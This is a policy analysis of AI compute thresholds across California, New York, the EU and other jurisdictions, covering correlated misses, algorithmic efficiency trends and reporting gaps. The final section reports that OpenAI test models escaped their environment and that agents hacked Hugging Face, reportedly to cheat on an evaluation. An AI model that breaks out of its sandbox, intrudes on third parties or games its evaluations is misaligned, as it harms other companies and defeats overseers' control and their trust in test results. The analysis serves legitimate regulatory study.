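Different counting rules don't necessarily change this. If New York counted only pre-training and California counted pre-training plus everything after it, California's total for any model would be at least as large as New York's. With the same threshold in both laws, New York would still cover a subset of California's models. That changes only if each regulator counts something the other leaves out. One might include the generation of synthetic data but not reinforcement learning, while the other did the reverse. Each could then cover a model that the other missed, though more or less by accident.

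All compute thresholds also share the errors of using compute as a proxy for danger, and those errors are probably larger for some models than for others. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) found that compute explains most of the leading models' performance, and that its share rose over time from 77 to 88 percent. For smaller models that reached a given level of performance, developers' own techniques and general algorithmic progress had become much more important. The study measured benchmark performance rather than danger, but it suggests that compute is least informative about smaller models, which high thresholds also leave out.

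A rule based on another metric can cover models that every compute threshold misses, because a model trained with little compute may have millions of users or do well in a hacking evaluation. But this works only if meeting the other metric is enough by itself to bring a model under the rule. South Korea's extra criteria and California's revenue test only narrow what the 10^26 threshold already covers.

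### Five models under different rules

Five hypothetical models illustrate the difference between a new number and a new metric. Models A, B and C are dangerous, and D and E are harmless. Three rules apply to them. Two are compute thresholds, and the third is a capability test that classifies every model correctly except A, which it wrongly clears.

| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Dangerous? | 10^26 threshold | 10^25 threshold | Capability test |
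|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3×10^26 | Yes | Covered | Covered | Missed |
| B | 5×10^25 | Yes | Missed | Covered | Covered |
| C | 6×10^24 | Yes | Missed | Missed | Covered |
| D | 2×10^26 | No | False alarm | False alarm | Left out |
| E | 2×10^25 | No | Left out | False alarm | Left out |

Now suppose that one jurisdiction uses the 10^26 threshold and a second jurisdiction chooses among the three rules. If both laws reach every developer, the results are:

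| Second jurisdiction's rule | Dangerous models covered by at least one law | Missed by both | False alarms | Correlation of misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^26 threshold | A | B, C | D | 1 |
| 10^25 threshold | A, B | C | D, E | 0.5 |
| Capability test | A, B, C | None | D | −1 |

The capability test and the 10^25 threshold each miss one in three dangerous models. The capability test is more useful as a second rule because the other jurisdiction's 10^26 threshold already catches the model it misses. The 10^25 threshold misses C, which the 10^26 threshold also misses.

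In the middle row, the 10^26 threshold contributes nothing, because the models it catches, A and D, are also above 10^25. The correlation of 0.5 could mislead a regulator into thinking that both thresholds contribute something. When two rules have different miss rates, their correlation can be well below 1 even if one catches only models that the other also catches. It is more useful to count how many dangerous models would be left uncovered if one of the laws disappeared.

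The example favours the capability test by having it miss only A. If the test had missed C instead, the pair would have left C uncovered, as the two thresholds do, although it would still have spared E. Real tests may also share a weakness with compute thresholds. Ansari points out that a modest model can become a powerful agent through "scaffolding", the software around it that supplies tools and memory and lets it work in repeated steps. Evaluators who tested the model without that software would underrate it, as would a regulator who looked only at its training compute.

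The order in which regulators apply the rules matters even more. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* mentions thresholds based jointly on compute and evaluation results as an option that policymakers have seldom considered. "Jointly" could mean that either rule is enough to cover a model, as in the table, or that a regulator tests only models above 10^26 and applies its strict duties only to those the test identifies as dangerous. In the second case, the regulator would test A and D and clear both, one of them wrongly, and would not test B or C at all. It would raise no false alarms, but it would miss every dangerous model, whereas the approach in the table covers them all.

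Fanshawe and colleagues describe the same weakness in medicine, where doctors often give a second test only to patients who tested positive on the first. To catch B and C, somebody has to test at least a sample of the models below the threshold or act on outside reports.

### Separate authors can make the same mistakes

Governments may still make the same errors even if they write their rules without looking at one another's. Software engineers once assumed that programs written separately would not share errors. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, a computer runs all the versions at once, and the system uses the majority's answer. If the versions fail independently, two of them will very rarely fail on the same input, so even mediocre programs can make up a reliable system.

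Knight and Leveson tested this assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). They gave students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, the same specification for an anti-missile program that reads simulated radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor. The students worked separately and were told not to discuss the project. The experiment included 27 programs, nine from Virginia and 18 from Irvine, each of which first had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson ran every program on a million random inputs and compared its 241 results for each input with those of a separate, heavily tested program.

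The 27 programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst gave a wrong result on just under 1 percent of the inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, compared with about 126 expected if they had failed independently. On two inputs, eight programs failed at once. Drawing the programs from two universities did not prevent this, since the shared faults in the preliminary analysis all involved programs from both.

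Some programmers independently made the same mistake. Four compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which is equivalent in exact mathematics but not on a computer that rounds its numbers. Others checked whether three points lay on a straight line but forgot one of the two ways that can happen. Knight and Leveson did not think the specification caused these mistakes, because they had already corrected it after an earlier experiment. They suggested that some parts of a problem may be harder than others, so different people go wrong in the same places.

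Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a leading advocate of N-version programming, and several of his former students rejected the result. They argued that Knight and Leveson had tested a casual classroom exercise rather than N-version programming. They thought a rigorous development process would have removed most of the faults, and that 200 acceptance tests were far too few for safety-critical software. The task was also small. Its specification was six pages long, and one student met it in 327 lines of code. A later UCLA study used a 64-page specification and a stricter process, and found very few identical faults among its six programs.

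In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that their programs failed less often than those in any UCLA experiment with published failure rates. The students had tested their own programs before the 200 acceptance tests, which only screened programs for the experiment. Both tasks were tiny by industrial standards, and UCLA's specification was long partly because it prescribed algorithms, which left its programmers less room to differ. The UCLA team had also counted identical faults without testing statistically whether failures coincided. Knight and Leveson added that *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*, from a NASA-led project with 20 programs from four universities, had reached the same conclusion.

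The reply is convincing on independence because the critics had no measurements of joint failures to counter it. It doesn't show that the result holds for large programs or professional teams, and Knight and Leveson had said from the start that the result might apply only to their problem. They had claimed that calculations based on independence would overstate the method's reliability, not that the method was useless.

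Recent experiments with AI-written code support both points. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the test with 48 programs that AI coding agents wrote from the original specification. Two or more programs failed together on 429 of a million inputs, compared with about 115 expected if the programs had failed independently. Majority voting among three programs still reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131. Much of that gain came from outvoting one very bad program, which caused more than half of all individual failures. The worst groups of three still failed on 419 inputs, because voting can't correct a mistake that most of the programs share.

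Using programs from different sources helps to some extent. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, used twelve AI models to write solutions to 224 programming problems. Voting among five solutions achieved 44 percent of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed, but less than 30 percent when all five came from the same model. Varying the AI model mattered far more than varying the programming language.

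One regulator may be enough to cover a dangerous model, whereas a voting system works only if most of its programs are right. But legislators read one another's bills, while the programmers were forbidden to confer, so the legislators' errors are likely to be more closely related than the programmers'. Even legislatures that never communicated could make related errors, because they could all choose training compute, the easiest thing to measure before a model exists.

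Two regulators can also miss the same model by making different mistakes. In their reply, Knight and Leveson report that programs often failed together because of faults that looked unrelated, sometimes in different parts of the code. Compute and revenue rules could miss the same model in a similar way. A small start-up usually has little revenue and can't afford a huge training run, so if it builds a dangerous model, it might fall below both thresholds. The two rules fail independently only if low revenue and low compute are unrelated among developers of dangerous models, which seems unlikely.

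Knight and Leveson observed that hardware designers look for ways all of the components could fail together and change the design to remove them, rather than relying on chance to make the errors differ. For regulators, that would mean listing the dangerous models that existing laws miss before choosing the next scope rule.

### When one regulator's catch helps another

So far the calculations have assumed that everybody is protected if one regulator catches a model. Suppose California misses the hacking model trained with 5×10^25 operations and the EU covers it. The EU's law may not apply to the developer if it never offers the model in Europe. Even if the law applies, Californians benefit only if the EU's findings reach someone who can act on them in California, or if the developer changes the model everywhere. A developer that retrains the model to refuse hacking requests will probably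 release the same version in both places, but adding a filter for European users or withdrawing from Europe would not protect Californians.

The formula can include this. Let h be the share of the EU's catches that also protect people in California, among the models that California itself misses. If both regulators have the same miss rate p, the probability that a dangerous model escapes both California's law and any help from the EU is

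P(no protection) = p − h(1 − ρ)p(1 − p)

If every catch carries over, h is 1 and this is the same as the original formula. With p = 0.2 and independent misses, the result is then 0.04. If only half of the catches carry over, it rises to 0.12, the same increase as raising the correlation from 0 to 0.5. If none do, it is 0.20, and the EU's law gives Californians no protection. Two governments could therefore write completely different scope rules and still lose most of the benefit because they don't exchange information. False alarms carry over too, since a developer may restrict a harmless model worldwide after a mistaken finding in one place.

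Harmful medicines are often withdrawn in only one country. Onakpoya, Heneghan and Aronson (2016), in *Post-marketing withdrawal of 462 medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions*, traced drugs that regulators or manufacturers took off the market between 1953 and 2013. Only 43 (9 percent) were withdrawn worldwide, while 179 (39 percent) were withdrawn in a single country. Onakpoya's team called for closer coordination between regulators and more openness about suspected reactions.

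Those figures probably exaggerate the failure to share. Some of the drugs may never have been on sale in other countries, and some withdrawals may have been false alarms, since about 70 percent rested on case reports rather than formal studies. But *Delays in the post-marketing withdrawal of drugs* found 16 drugs linked to deaths that stayed on sale in some countries after others had withdrawn them. Norway and Sweden withdrew the painkiller metamizole in 1974, decades before India did.

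Regulators can also respond differently to the same warning. After the diabetes drug troglitazone caused fatal liver damage, it came off the market in the UK but stayed on sale in the United States with a new label that required more liver monitoring. An AI regulator that receives another's findings may likewise decide that a smaller change is enough, and it also needs the legal power to make that change. If California's law doesn't cover the hacking model, a warning from Brussels doesn't by itself bring the model under the state's frontier AI duties.

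## How fast do efficiency gains make a fixed threshold outdated?

The later a developer trains a dangerous model, the more likely it is to fall below a fixed threshold, because researchers keep finding ways to reach the same ability with fewer operations. A hacking model that takes 2×10^26 operations to train this year might take 7×10^25 next year. California's threshold would cover the first model and miss the second, although both could do the same damage.

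Algorithmic efficiency is the amount of capability a developer gets from a given amount of training compute. It improves when developers find better model designs, training methods or data. Researchers express an improvement as a compute-equivalent gain. If a new method needs 10^24 FLOP to match the capability the old one reached with 4×10^24 FLOP, the gain is 4.

If the compute needed for a fixed capability falls by a factor g each year, a capability that needs C now will need this much after t years:

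C / g^t

Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, an analysis of how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI development, cites estimates of g from 3 to 60. For a capability that needs 10^26 FLOP now, the results are:

| Yearly factor g | After one year | After three years | Time to fall from 10^26 to 10^25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3.3×10^25 | 3.7×10^24 | 2.1 years |
| 10 | 10^25 | 10^23 | 1 year |
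| 60 | 1.7×10^24 | 4.6×10^20 | Under 7 months |

The last column shows how much longer the EU's lower threshold covers a capability than the American states' threshold does. A capability that needs C FLOP falls below a threshold T after log(C/T) / log(g) years. If the hacking ability initially takes 3×10^26 FLOP and g is 3, it drops below 10^26 after one year and below 10^25 after 3.1 years.

These figures are illustrations, and no rate should be extrapolated indefinitely. A single Nvidia A100 chip running at full speed could perform 4.6×10^20 operations in about two and a half weeks. A yearly rate estimated from past models can't show that so little training could produce a frontier model's abilities.

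### Where the estimates come from

The low end of the range comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They collected results from hundreds of language models from 2012 to 2023 and fitted a scaling law, a formula that relates a model's loss to its number of parameters and amount of training data. In their version, the same parameters and data counted for more each year, and they used the rate of that increase to measure progress. The compute needed for a given loss halved about every eight months, which makes g about 2.8. They estimated a 22,000-fold gain over the whole period.

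*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) reached a similar figure, about 3.5 a year, from different evidence. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete, measured by how long the task takes a person. The study compared time horizon with training compute within two model families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, and used the relationship to estimate algorithmic progress. Barnett relies on later estimates by Ho (2026) and Scher (2025) for the higher values in the range.

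Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to reproduce the 22,000-fold gain in experiments. They changed one component of a small model at a time and measured how much compute each version needed to reach the same loss. Most changes reduced the compute needed by less than half. Together, the changes reduced it by a factor of about 8, including the switch from the older LSTM design to the Transformer design behind today's language models. Adding other researchers' estimates for better data, better ways of splitting text into tokens and mixture-of-experts designs raised the total to about 76, still almost 300 times smaller than 22,000.

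Gundlach and colleagues attribute most of the difference to scale. When they trained LSTMs and Transformers of increasing size, the Transformer's advantage grew from about 8 times at an easy target to 29 times at a harder one. They extrapolated this trend to 1.3×10^22 FLOP, their figure for a 2023 training run, and got a total gain of about 3,360 times, or 2.1 times a year. On a logarithmic scale, 88 percent of that gain came from the move to Transformers and a better balance between model size and amount of data, both of which help more in larger runs.

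The two yearly rates are closer than they look. Spread evenly over the same eleven years, a 22,000-fold gain is about 2.5 times a year rather than 2.8. The experimental results are also quite uncertain. The largest model had 29 million parameters, more than 10,000 times fewer than Llama 3.1 405B, and a small error in the measured trend becomes a large one when extrapolated to 10^22 FLOP. The legal thresholds are 1,000 to 10,000 times higher than that.

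Data was the main thing the experiments left out. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, paired public model designs and datasets from each year between 2019 and 2025 and trained a model on every combination. At 10^19 FLOP, better data improved efficiency 12-fold and better designs 3.7-fold. The two gains were mostly independent, so together they multiply to about 44-fold over six years, or a little under 1.9 times a year. Patel and Han suspect that data quality matters less for large models, which have more room for mediocre text. They also think better designs were valuable mainly because they made huge training runs possible, a benefit that a small experiment doesn't measure.

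### Gains that depend on scale

If many improvements work best in large training runs, the formula C / g^t does not correctly predict how the compute needed for a given capability will keep falling. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an invented example in which a new design reduces the compute needed by a factor of 1.1 at 10^20 FLOP and by a factor of 4 at 10^25 FLOP. A capability that took 10^25 FLOP would now need 2.5×10^24, while one that took 10^20 FLOP would need about 9×10^19.

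The first few improvements could therefore greatly reduce the compute needed for a capability just above a threshold of 10^26. But each one also moves the capability down to a scale where the next improvement of this kind saves less compute. So the one-year figures in the table are more believable than the three-year figures, and the tiny number at g = 60 is the least believable.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) includes an extreme case in which better algorithms eventually stop reducing the compute that a capability needs. If T is training compute and A is the quality of the available algorithms, the usual assumption is that capability equals A × T, so better algorithms always reduce the compute needed. In the extreme case, capability equals T multiplied by whichever is smaller, A or T. Once A exceeds T, capability is T², and a given capability takes the same compute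 however much the algorithms improve.

Regulators shouldn't count on that. As the same paper points out, developers may have produced algorithms that favour large runs because their runs were getting larger. If a chip shortage, for instance, gave them more reason to train small models, they might find more methods that work at small scale.

Such research needs little compute. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) catalogues 36 improvements used in two open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. About half could have been developed with no more compute than it took to train GPT-2, a language model from 2019. The experiments in the original Transformer paper took about 4×10^19 FLOP, 2.5 million times less than the American threshold. Barnett counted only published experiments, leaving out failures and the secret methods of closed laboratories, so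 the true amount of compute was higher. But researchers can evidently invent a method with little compute even when it takes a large training run to get the full benefit.

### Why the estimates disagree

The estimates disagree mainly over how model size affects efficiency gains. Ho and colleagues considered gains that grow with scale but left them out of their main formula, because they had almost no weight in the versions that included them. Gundlach and colleagues found such gains directly. Historical data can hardly settle the matter, because developers tended to use the newest methods in their largest runs. Gundlach and colleagues cite Whitfill (2025), who argues that correcting for this could cut the 22,000 figure by about a factor of ten, which would bring it close to the 3,360 that Gundlach and colleagues found.

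The measured rate of efficiency gains also depends on the baseline. Suppose that developers adopt a mixture-of-experts design that always halves the compute a standard Transformer would need, and then train larger models every year. According to Gundlach and colleagues, the apparent gain over an LSTM grows by about 63 percent a year, because the LSTM becomes less efficient relative to the new design as models get larger. The gain over the standard Transformer stays at a factor of 2, so its growth rate is zero. A regulator wants to know how much less compute developers will need next year than this year, so the right baseline is current practice. Rates measured against designs from 2012 can overstate how fast a threshold becomes outdated.

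The studies also measure different things. Ho and Gundlach use loss, Patel and Han use ten fairly easy benchmarks, and the time-horizon study uses the length of tasks. None measures the compute needed to train a model that can help someone build a weapon or break into a hospital network. That amount could fall faster or slower than the compute needed for general ability. Gundlach's estimate stops in 2023 and excludes reinforcement learning, a later training stage that rewards a model for good results and has since become a major source of improvement.

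The best-documented values of g are around 2 to 3.5, but the evidence is mostly for the initial training run and mostly for older or smaller models. For current models, g could well be higher once all their later training is included. This uncertainty matters more than any single estimate, because a legislature that revises its threshold every three years would face a ninefold change between revisions at g = 2.1 and a thousandfold change at g = 10.

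### A faster fall in 2026

The newest evidence is OpenAI's own record of its models' pretraining loss, which measures how badly they predict unseen text before any later training. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the record in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) and proposed that developers use pretraining loss to compare models and set shared safety standards.

In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed pretraining loss for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. They covered 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same sample of OpenAI's code. The loss (here the logarithm of perplexity) fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026. Since February 2026 it has fallen by about 0.156 a year, seven times as fast.

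This doesn't mean that g has risen sevenfold, because a larger training run would lower loss without any gain in efficiency. The timing may be misleading too. The LessWrong user gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then released the accumulated progress all at once. An OpenAI executive had described the model from around the time of the break as the product of two years of research. If gw is right, the steep line shouldn't be projected forward.

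The philosopher Toby Ord is concerned that the shape of the curve is an artifact, according to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026). Mowshowitz doubts that it is, but notes that the test sample was small and that OpenAI changed how its models split text into tokens partway through the series. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report, adds that two broad indexes of capability show no matching break. METR tentatively attributes this mismatch to differences in how much models gain from writing longer outputs.

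Even if gw is right, the episode counts against a fixed threshold. When progress comes in bursts, the compute needed for a capability can fall below the threshold between two yearly reviews, and regulators relying on a rate averaged over the quiet years would not have expected it.

### Capability from outside the main training run

OpenAI's models have also improved a lot while their pretraining hardly changed. Mowshowitz points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, had similar pretraining loss. Most of OpenAI's progress between them came from later training and from "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, compares GPT-4o with the reasoning model o3. Their pretraining losses were about the same, but GPT-4o had a capability score of 127 and o3 had 149, and much of the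 difference came from reinforcement learning.

Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, argues against using loss as a limit because it leaves out the reinforcement learning stage. A compute threshold can cover that stage if the law counts compute from later stages, as California's does. But the threshold counts every operation equally, and an operation spent on reinforcement learning may raise capability much more than one spent on pretraining.

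Ivanov (2026), in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimated how quickly open-weight reasoning models improve without better pretraining. At a fixed pretraining loss, their capability rose about half as fast as it did at the open-weight frontier, with a 95 percent range of 35 to 75 percent. Ivanov isn't sure this holds for the leading closed models.

Training thresholds don't count the computation a model uses when it answers questions. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate by Ho and Berg (2025) that the switch to reasoning models improved performance as much as a tenfold increase in pretraining compute would have, though reasoning models use much more computation for each answer. If so, a reasoning model trained with 10^25 FLOP would match a conventional one trained with 10^26, a difference as large as the gap between the EU and American thresholds.

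Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that progress sped up on three of its four capability measures at about the time developers began using more computation per answer and more reinforcement learning. Because these changes happened together, the data can't show how much each contributed. The paper found no speed-up on the fourth measure, a coding test that gives a model only five attempts and no outside tools, possibly because recent training has not focused on such restricted conditions.

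Barnett suggests that using a model with a lot of computation may still require large clusters of chips, which are easier for governments to monitor. But Barnett also notes that a model trained on 10,000 or even 100,000 chips can run on a small cluster. Ansari adds that developers can now compress capable models until they run on consumer hardware, where no cloud company sees what users do with them.

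### Distillation and different kinds of model

Distillation shortens the time between the first model with a dangerous ability and the first model below the threshold with that ability, because it lets a developer give a small model much of a large model's ability with a fraction of the compute. *Beyond FLOPs*, a commentary by the lawyers Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn, uses distillation as an example of why compute measures a model's sophistication only indirectly. It also reports that a bill proposed in Arizona, HB 4098, includes the same distillation rule as New York's original act. Arizona's drafters had borrowed the rule from New York, which later deleted it.

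Distillation can give regulators a warning that general efficiency gains don't. A distilled model needs a parent model, and a parent above the threshold has already triggered its developer's duties, at least where the law reaches that developer. If evaluators found the parent dangerous, regulators would know what to look for in smaller models.

Different kinds of models also need different amounts of compute to get similar results. Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn mention Griffin, a Google DeepMind design that performed about as well as comparable Transformers after training on less than a sixth as many tokens. If the models have the same number of parameters, the formula from the first section (six operations per parameter per token) gives less than a sixth of the compute. At a sixth, a model could match a Transformer trained with 3×10^26 FLOP, which is above the American threshold, while using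 only 5×10^25, which is below it. Griffin's advantage might not hold at that size, because efficiency gains can change a lot with scale. Training on images and sound can also take more operations than training on text alone, so a model trained on them may have less language ability than a text-only model trained with the same compute.

Lawmakers can set separate thresholds for different kinds of model. The US Treasury's rule on investment in Chinese AI companies, in force since January 2025, prohibits certain transactions involving models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, or more than 10^24 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. Separate thresholds can account for a known difference between kinds of model, but each one still becomes outdated as methods improve.

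Developers may also hold a model below a threshold on purpose, so regulators can't assume that every miss is an accident of technical progress.

### Larger training runs cause the opposite problem

While the compute needed for a fixed capability falls, developers' largest training runs keep growing. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* estimates that their compute doubles about every six months, or quadruples every year. At that rate, the largest run in two years will use 16 times as much compute as today's largest. GPT-4, one of the models the EU wanted to cover in 2023, is still above the compute threshold but is now far behind the frontier.

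In May 2026, Epoch AI counted three models above 10^26 and around fifteen between 10^25 and 10^26. Both counts are likely to rise quickly. If developers quadruple their compute in a year, every model now above 2.5×10^25 will have a successor above 10^26. A threshold that once covered a few leading models would then cover the ordinary products of many companies, and a regulator with a fixed staff would have less time for each.

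These two trends seem to call for opposite remedies. Barnett, discussing a proposed international ban on training above a set amount of compute, concludes that governments must lower the threshold as methods improve. Erben and colleagues recommended raising the EU's threshold to 10^26. Their recommendations conflict because the two thresholds serve different purposes.

If a law aims to prevent a particular harm, such as an attack on a hospital network, the threshold has to fall as the compute needed to train a model capable of that harm falls. A model trained with 10^26 FLOP in 2026 is also more capable than one trained with the same compute in 2023, so covering it isn't a mistake just because larger models exist. If a law instead aims at the most advanced models because nobody yet understands them, the threshold has to rise as the largest training runs grow.

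The EU AI Act defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models, which favours a rising threshold. California's law addresses catastrophic risk, which favours a falling one, although the law applies to what it calls "frontier" models. If both governments adjusted their thresholds to fit these aims, the EU's could eventually exceed California's.

A single threshold can't track both the largest training runs and a fixed capability for long. At g = 3 and fourfold yearly growth in training runs, the largest run and the compute needed for a fixed capability move apart by a factor of 12 every year. If they start equal, the largest run uses 144 times the compute needed for that capability after two years. A threshold set at the largest run would then miss models that have the original capability, while one set at the compute needed for that capability would cover many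 models far below the frontier.

### Hooker's critique and the replies

In 2024 the computer scientist Sara Hooker argued that these problems make compute thresholds a shortsighted policy. As Ansari summarizes the argument, the link between training compute and risk is unstable, and more compute doesn't always mean more risk. Thresholds also ignore improvements developers make after training and how people use the finished model. If Hooker is right, updating the threshold every few years won't help much, because the link between compute and risk keeps changing too.

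Defenders of thresholds accept much of this. According to Ansari, Pistillo and colleagues consider thresholds a practical tool but want them combined with capability tests and monitoring after release. Ansari calls the framework by Erben and colleagues the most technically detailed defence, but notes that it covers only training and leaves enforcement at the time of use unsolved. Heim and Koessler's case for using compute as a cheap first filter is consistent with these views.

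Companies and their critics have had a similar debate over California's law. Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn quote Anthropic, which endorsed the law and called 10^26 "an acceptable starting point" but warned that it might not cover some powerful models. An industry group, the Chamber of Progress, called the threshold an arbitrary proxy for capability and risk.

For the largest models, the evidence on efficiency gives defenders of compute thresholds some support. If the biggest gains appear only in large runs, a developer with little compute can't catch up by copying the leaders' methods, and the leaders will stay above any sensible threshold. But OpenAI's models improved greatly for almost three years while their pretraining loss barely moved, which fits Hooker's argument. Hooker's objection is strongest for small models and for those that do most of their computation when used, because training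 compute is a poor measure for them both as a first filter and as a final test.

### Copied thresholds become outdated together

If California, New York and Illinois all keep 10^26, and the compute needed for a dangerous ability falls below that figure in June 2027, all three lose automatic coverage in the same month. With different thresholds, they would lose it one after another. At g = 3, a state with a threshold of 3×10^25 would have about another year, and could treat the first miss elsewhere as a warning to act. All three laws also begin to cover outdated models at the same rate, which is the other kind of error.

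Different review dates can break this pattern even when the numbers start out the same. California's Department of Technology must make its first recommendations by 1 January 2027, while New York's first are due in 2028 and Illinois's in 2029. If each legislature acted promptly, California would change its definition about two years before Illinois. In two years the required compute falls by a factor of 9 at g = 3 and by 100 at g = 10, so California could cover many models that Illinois still missed. The staggered dates help only if the later states do their own reviews instead of copying California's new figure a year or two late.

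Some governments can also update their thresholds faster than others. South Korea's government and the European Commission can change theirs without a new law, while California's officials have to wait for the legislature. The AI Act sets no formula for how the Commission should change its threshold.

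## What did the thresholds miss in 2026?

SB 53, California's frontier AI law, requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state. In July 2026, about half a year after the law took effect, two models that OpenAI was testing internally got out of their test environment, reached the open internet and broke into Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models and datasets. The breach did not trigger the reporting duty, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, and OpenAI announced the breach voluntarily.

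A law can fail to require a report in three ways. The most obvious is that the model falls below the compute threshold. The law may also cover the model but not treat what happened as a reportable incident, or it may apply only after the developer releases the model. Lowering the threshold would fix only the first problem, so we need to know the reason to tell which gap other states copied from California.

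### What happened in July

About 700 agents took part in the Hugging Face breach without human direction, according to *'Autonomous' Hacking of Hugging Face Prompts CA to Sue OpenAI* (Lecher, 2026). An agent is a running copy of a model that uses software tools to work through a task. The agents were reportedly looking for information that would help them cheat on one of OpenAI's own evaluations (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). Hugging Face found that they had accessed five customer datasets, but found no effect on any other customer-facing datasets or models (News Made Clear, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI test safety after Hugging Face breach*).

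Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar escapes within days. Constantin reports that none of these incidents triggered California's law either.

### Why SB 53 required no report

SB 53 recognizes four kinds of critical safety incident:

1. Someone gains unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), alters them or steals them, and death or bodily injury results.
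2. A catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm.
3. The developer loses control of a frontier model, which causes death or bodily injury.
4. A frontier model uses deception against its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. Behaviour in a test designed to provoke such deception doesn't count.

The second and fourth depend on the law's definition of catastrophic risk. A single incident must kill or seriously injure over 50 people, or cause property losses above $1 billion, and the model must contribute to it through certain kinds of conduct. KPMG's (2026) comparison of the California and New York laws lists these for both states, including cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight and evading the control of the developer or user.

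The July breach involved both those kinds of conduct. California's legislators had therefore foreseen this type of event quite accurately, but they set the required harm far above what happened. Nobody is known to have been hurt, and access to five datasets falls far short of $1 billion in damage.

It is less clear whether this counts as the fourth kind of incident. The models got around OpenAI's controls, and the evaluation seems to have been designed to measure their hacking ability, not whether they would deceive OpenAI. A lawyer could argue that an uninstructed attack on another company shows an increased risk of a much larger attack. But breaking out of a test environment is not necessarily deception, and the word "materially" is very open to interpretation.

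Pho (2026) reports in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that, in California's view, the hack did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold. "Threshold" here most naturally refers to the seriousness of the incident, not the amount of training compute.

The compute threshold could still have been a second obstacle. SB 53 requires developers to report only incidents that involve their frontier models, those above 10^26 operations. In the statutory text that CounselStack reproduces, developers are "encouraged, but not required" to report incidents involving their other foundation models. The threshold applies to each model separately, so a company with one model above 10^26 and nine below it has no duty to report an incident involving any of the nine.

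That limit came from a late compromise. A September 2025 California Assembly analysis lists the exclusion of foundation models below the compute threshold among several changes made to address opponents' concerns. Those changes also raised the revenue test from $100 million to $500 million and removed the independent audits that an earlier version would have required from 2030.

How much compute OpenAI used for the two models isn't public, but its request to California a month later offers a weak clue. OpenAI asked the legislature to extend SB 53 to frontier models still in training or evaluation, and to make developers monitor them for conduct that could defeat another company's security and expose its confidential data. As Constantin and Quiroz-Gutierrez describe it, the request didn't seek to change the law's compute definition. If the two models had been below the 10^26 threshold, the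 amendments would not have covered the incident that prompted them. OpenAI presumably knew how much compute it had used, so it probably didn't think the threshold was the problem.

The request may also have had a commercial motive. Quiroz-Gutierrez cites an expert who thinks tougher rules could protect OpenAI's lead, because smaller competitors would find the safeguards harder to afford. OpenAI had said its new controls caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". It had also lobbied against SB 53 the year before.

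The third possible reason, that OpenAI had not released the models, is the weakest under California law. According to the National Law Review's summary of the definition, a company becomes a frontier developer once it has trained or started to train a frontier model. The duty to report incidents does not depend on release. The California Legislature's *SB 53* also provides for large developers to send the state confidential summaries of catastrophic risks from their internal use of frontier models.

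OpenAI's proposal would still have added something to SB 53, which requires developers to report the incidents they discover but imposes no general duty to monitor a model during training in order to discover them. The law's definition is also awkward when a model escapes before training ends. If a developer plans a run of 2×10^26 operations and the model escapes after 6×10^25, the company is already a frontier developer, but the model has not yet used enough compute to be a frontier model.

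The table shows what would have happened if California had changed only one part of the law.

| Possible reason | What SB 53 provides | Would changing this alone have made the breach reportable? |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Reports are voluntary for models at or below 10^26 operations | Probably not, because the harm was still too small |
| Definition of an incident | Injury, catastrophic harm, or deception that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk | Yes, if the models were above 10^26 |
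| Unreleased status | The duty to report doesn't depend on release | No |

### The bill that Newsom vetoed

SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, had the same threshold of 10^26 operations but defined a safety incident much more broadly. A developer would have had 72 hours to report an event that demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm, even if the harm had not yet occurred. The listed events included a model acting on its own in ways that no user had requested, and a critical failure of technical controls.

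Lawyers could have disputed whether the July breach "demonstrably" increased the risk of something worse, but it fits the vetoed bill's wording far better than SB 53's. The breach would therefore probably have been classified differently under the two California texts, even though they set the same compute threshold. State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both, used this story to argue against the veto, and Pho reports his view that Newsom should have accepted the original bill. Wiener has an obvious interest in that conclusion, but the two definitions support it on this point.

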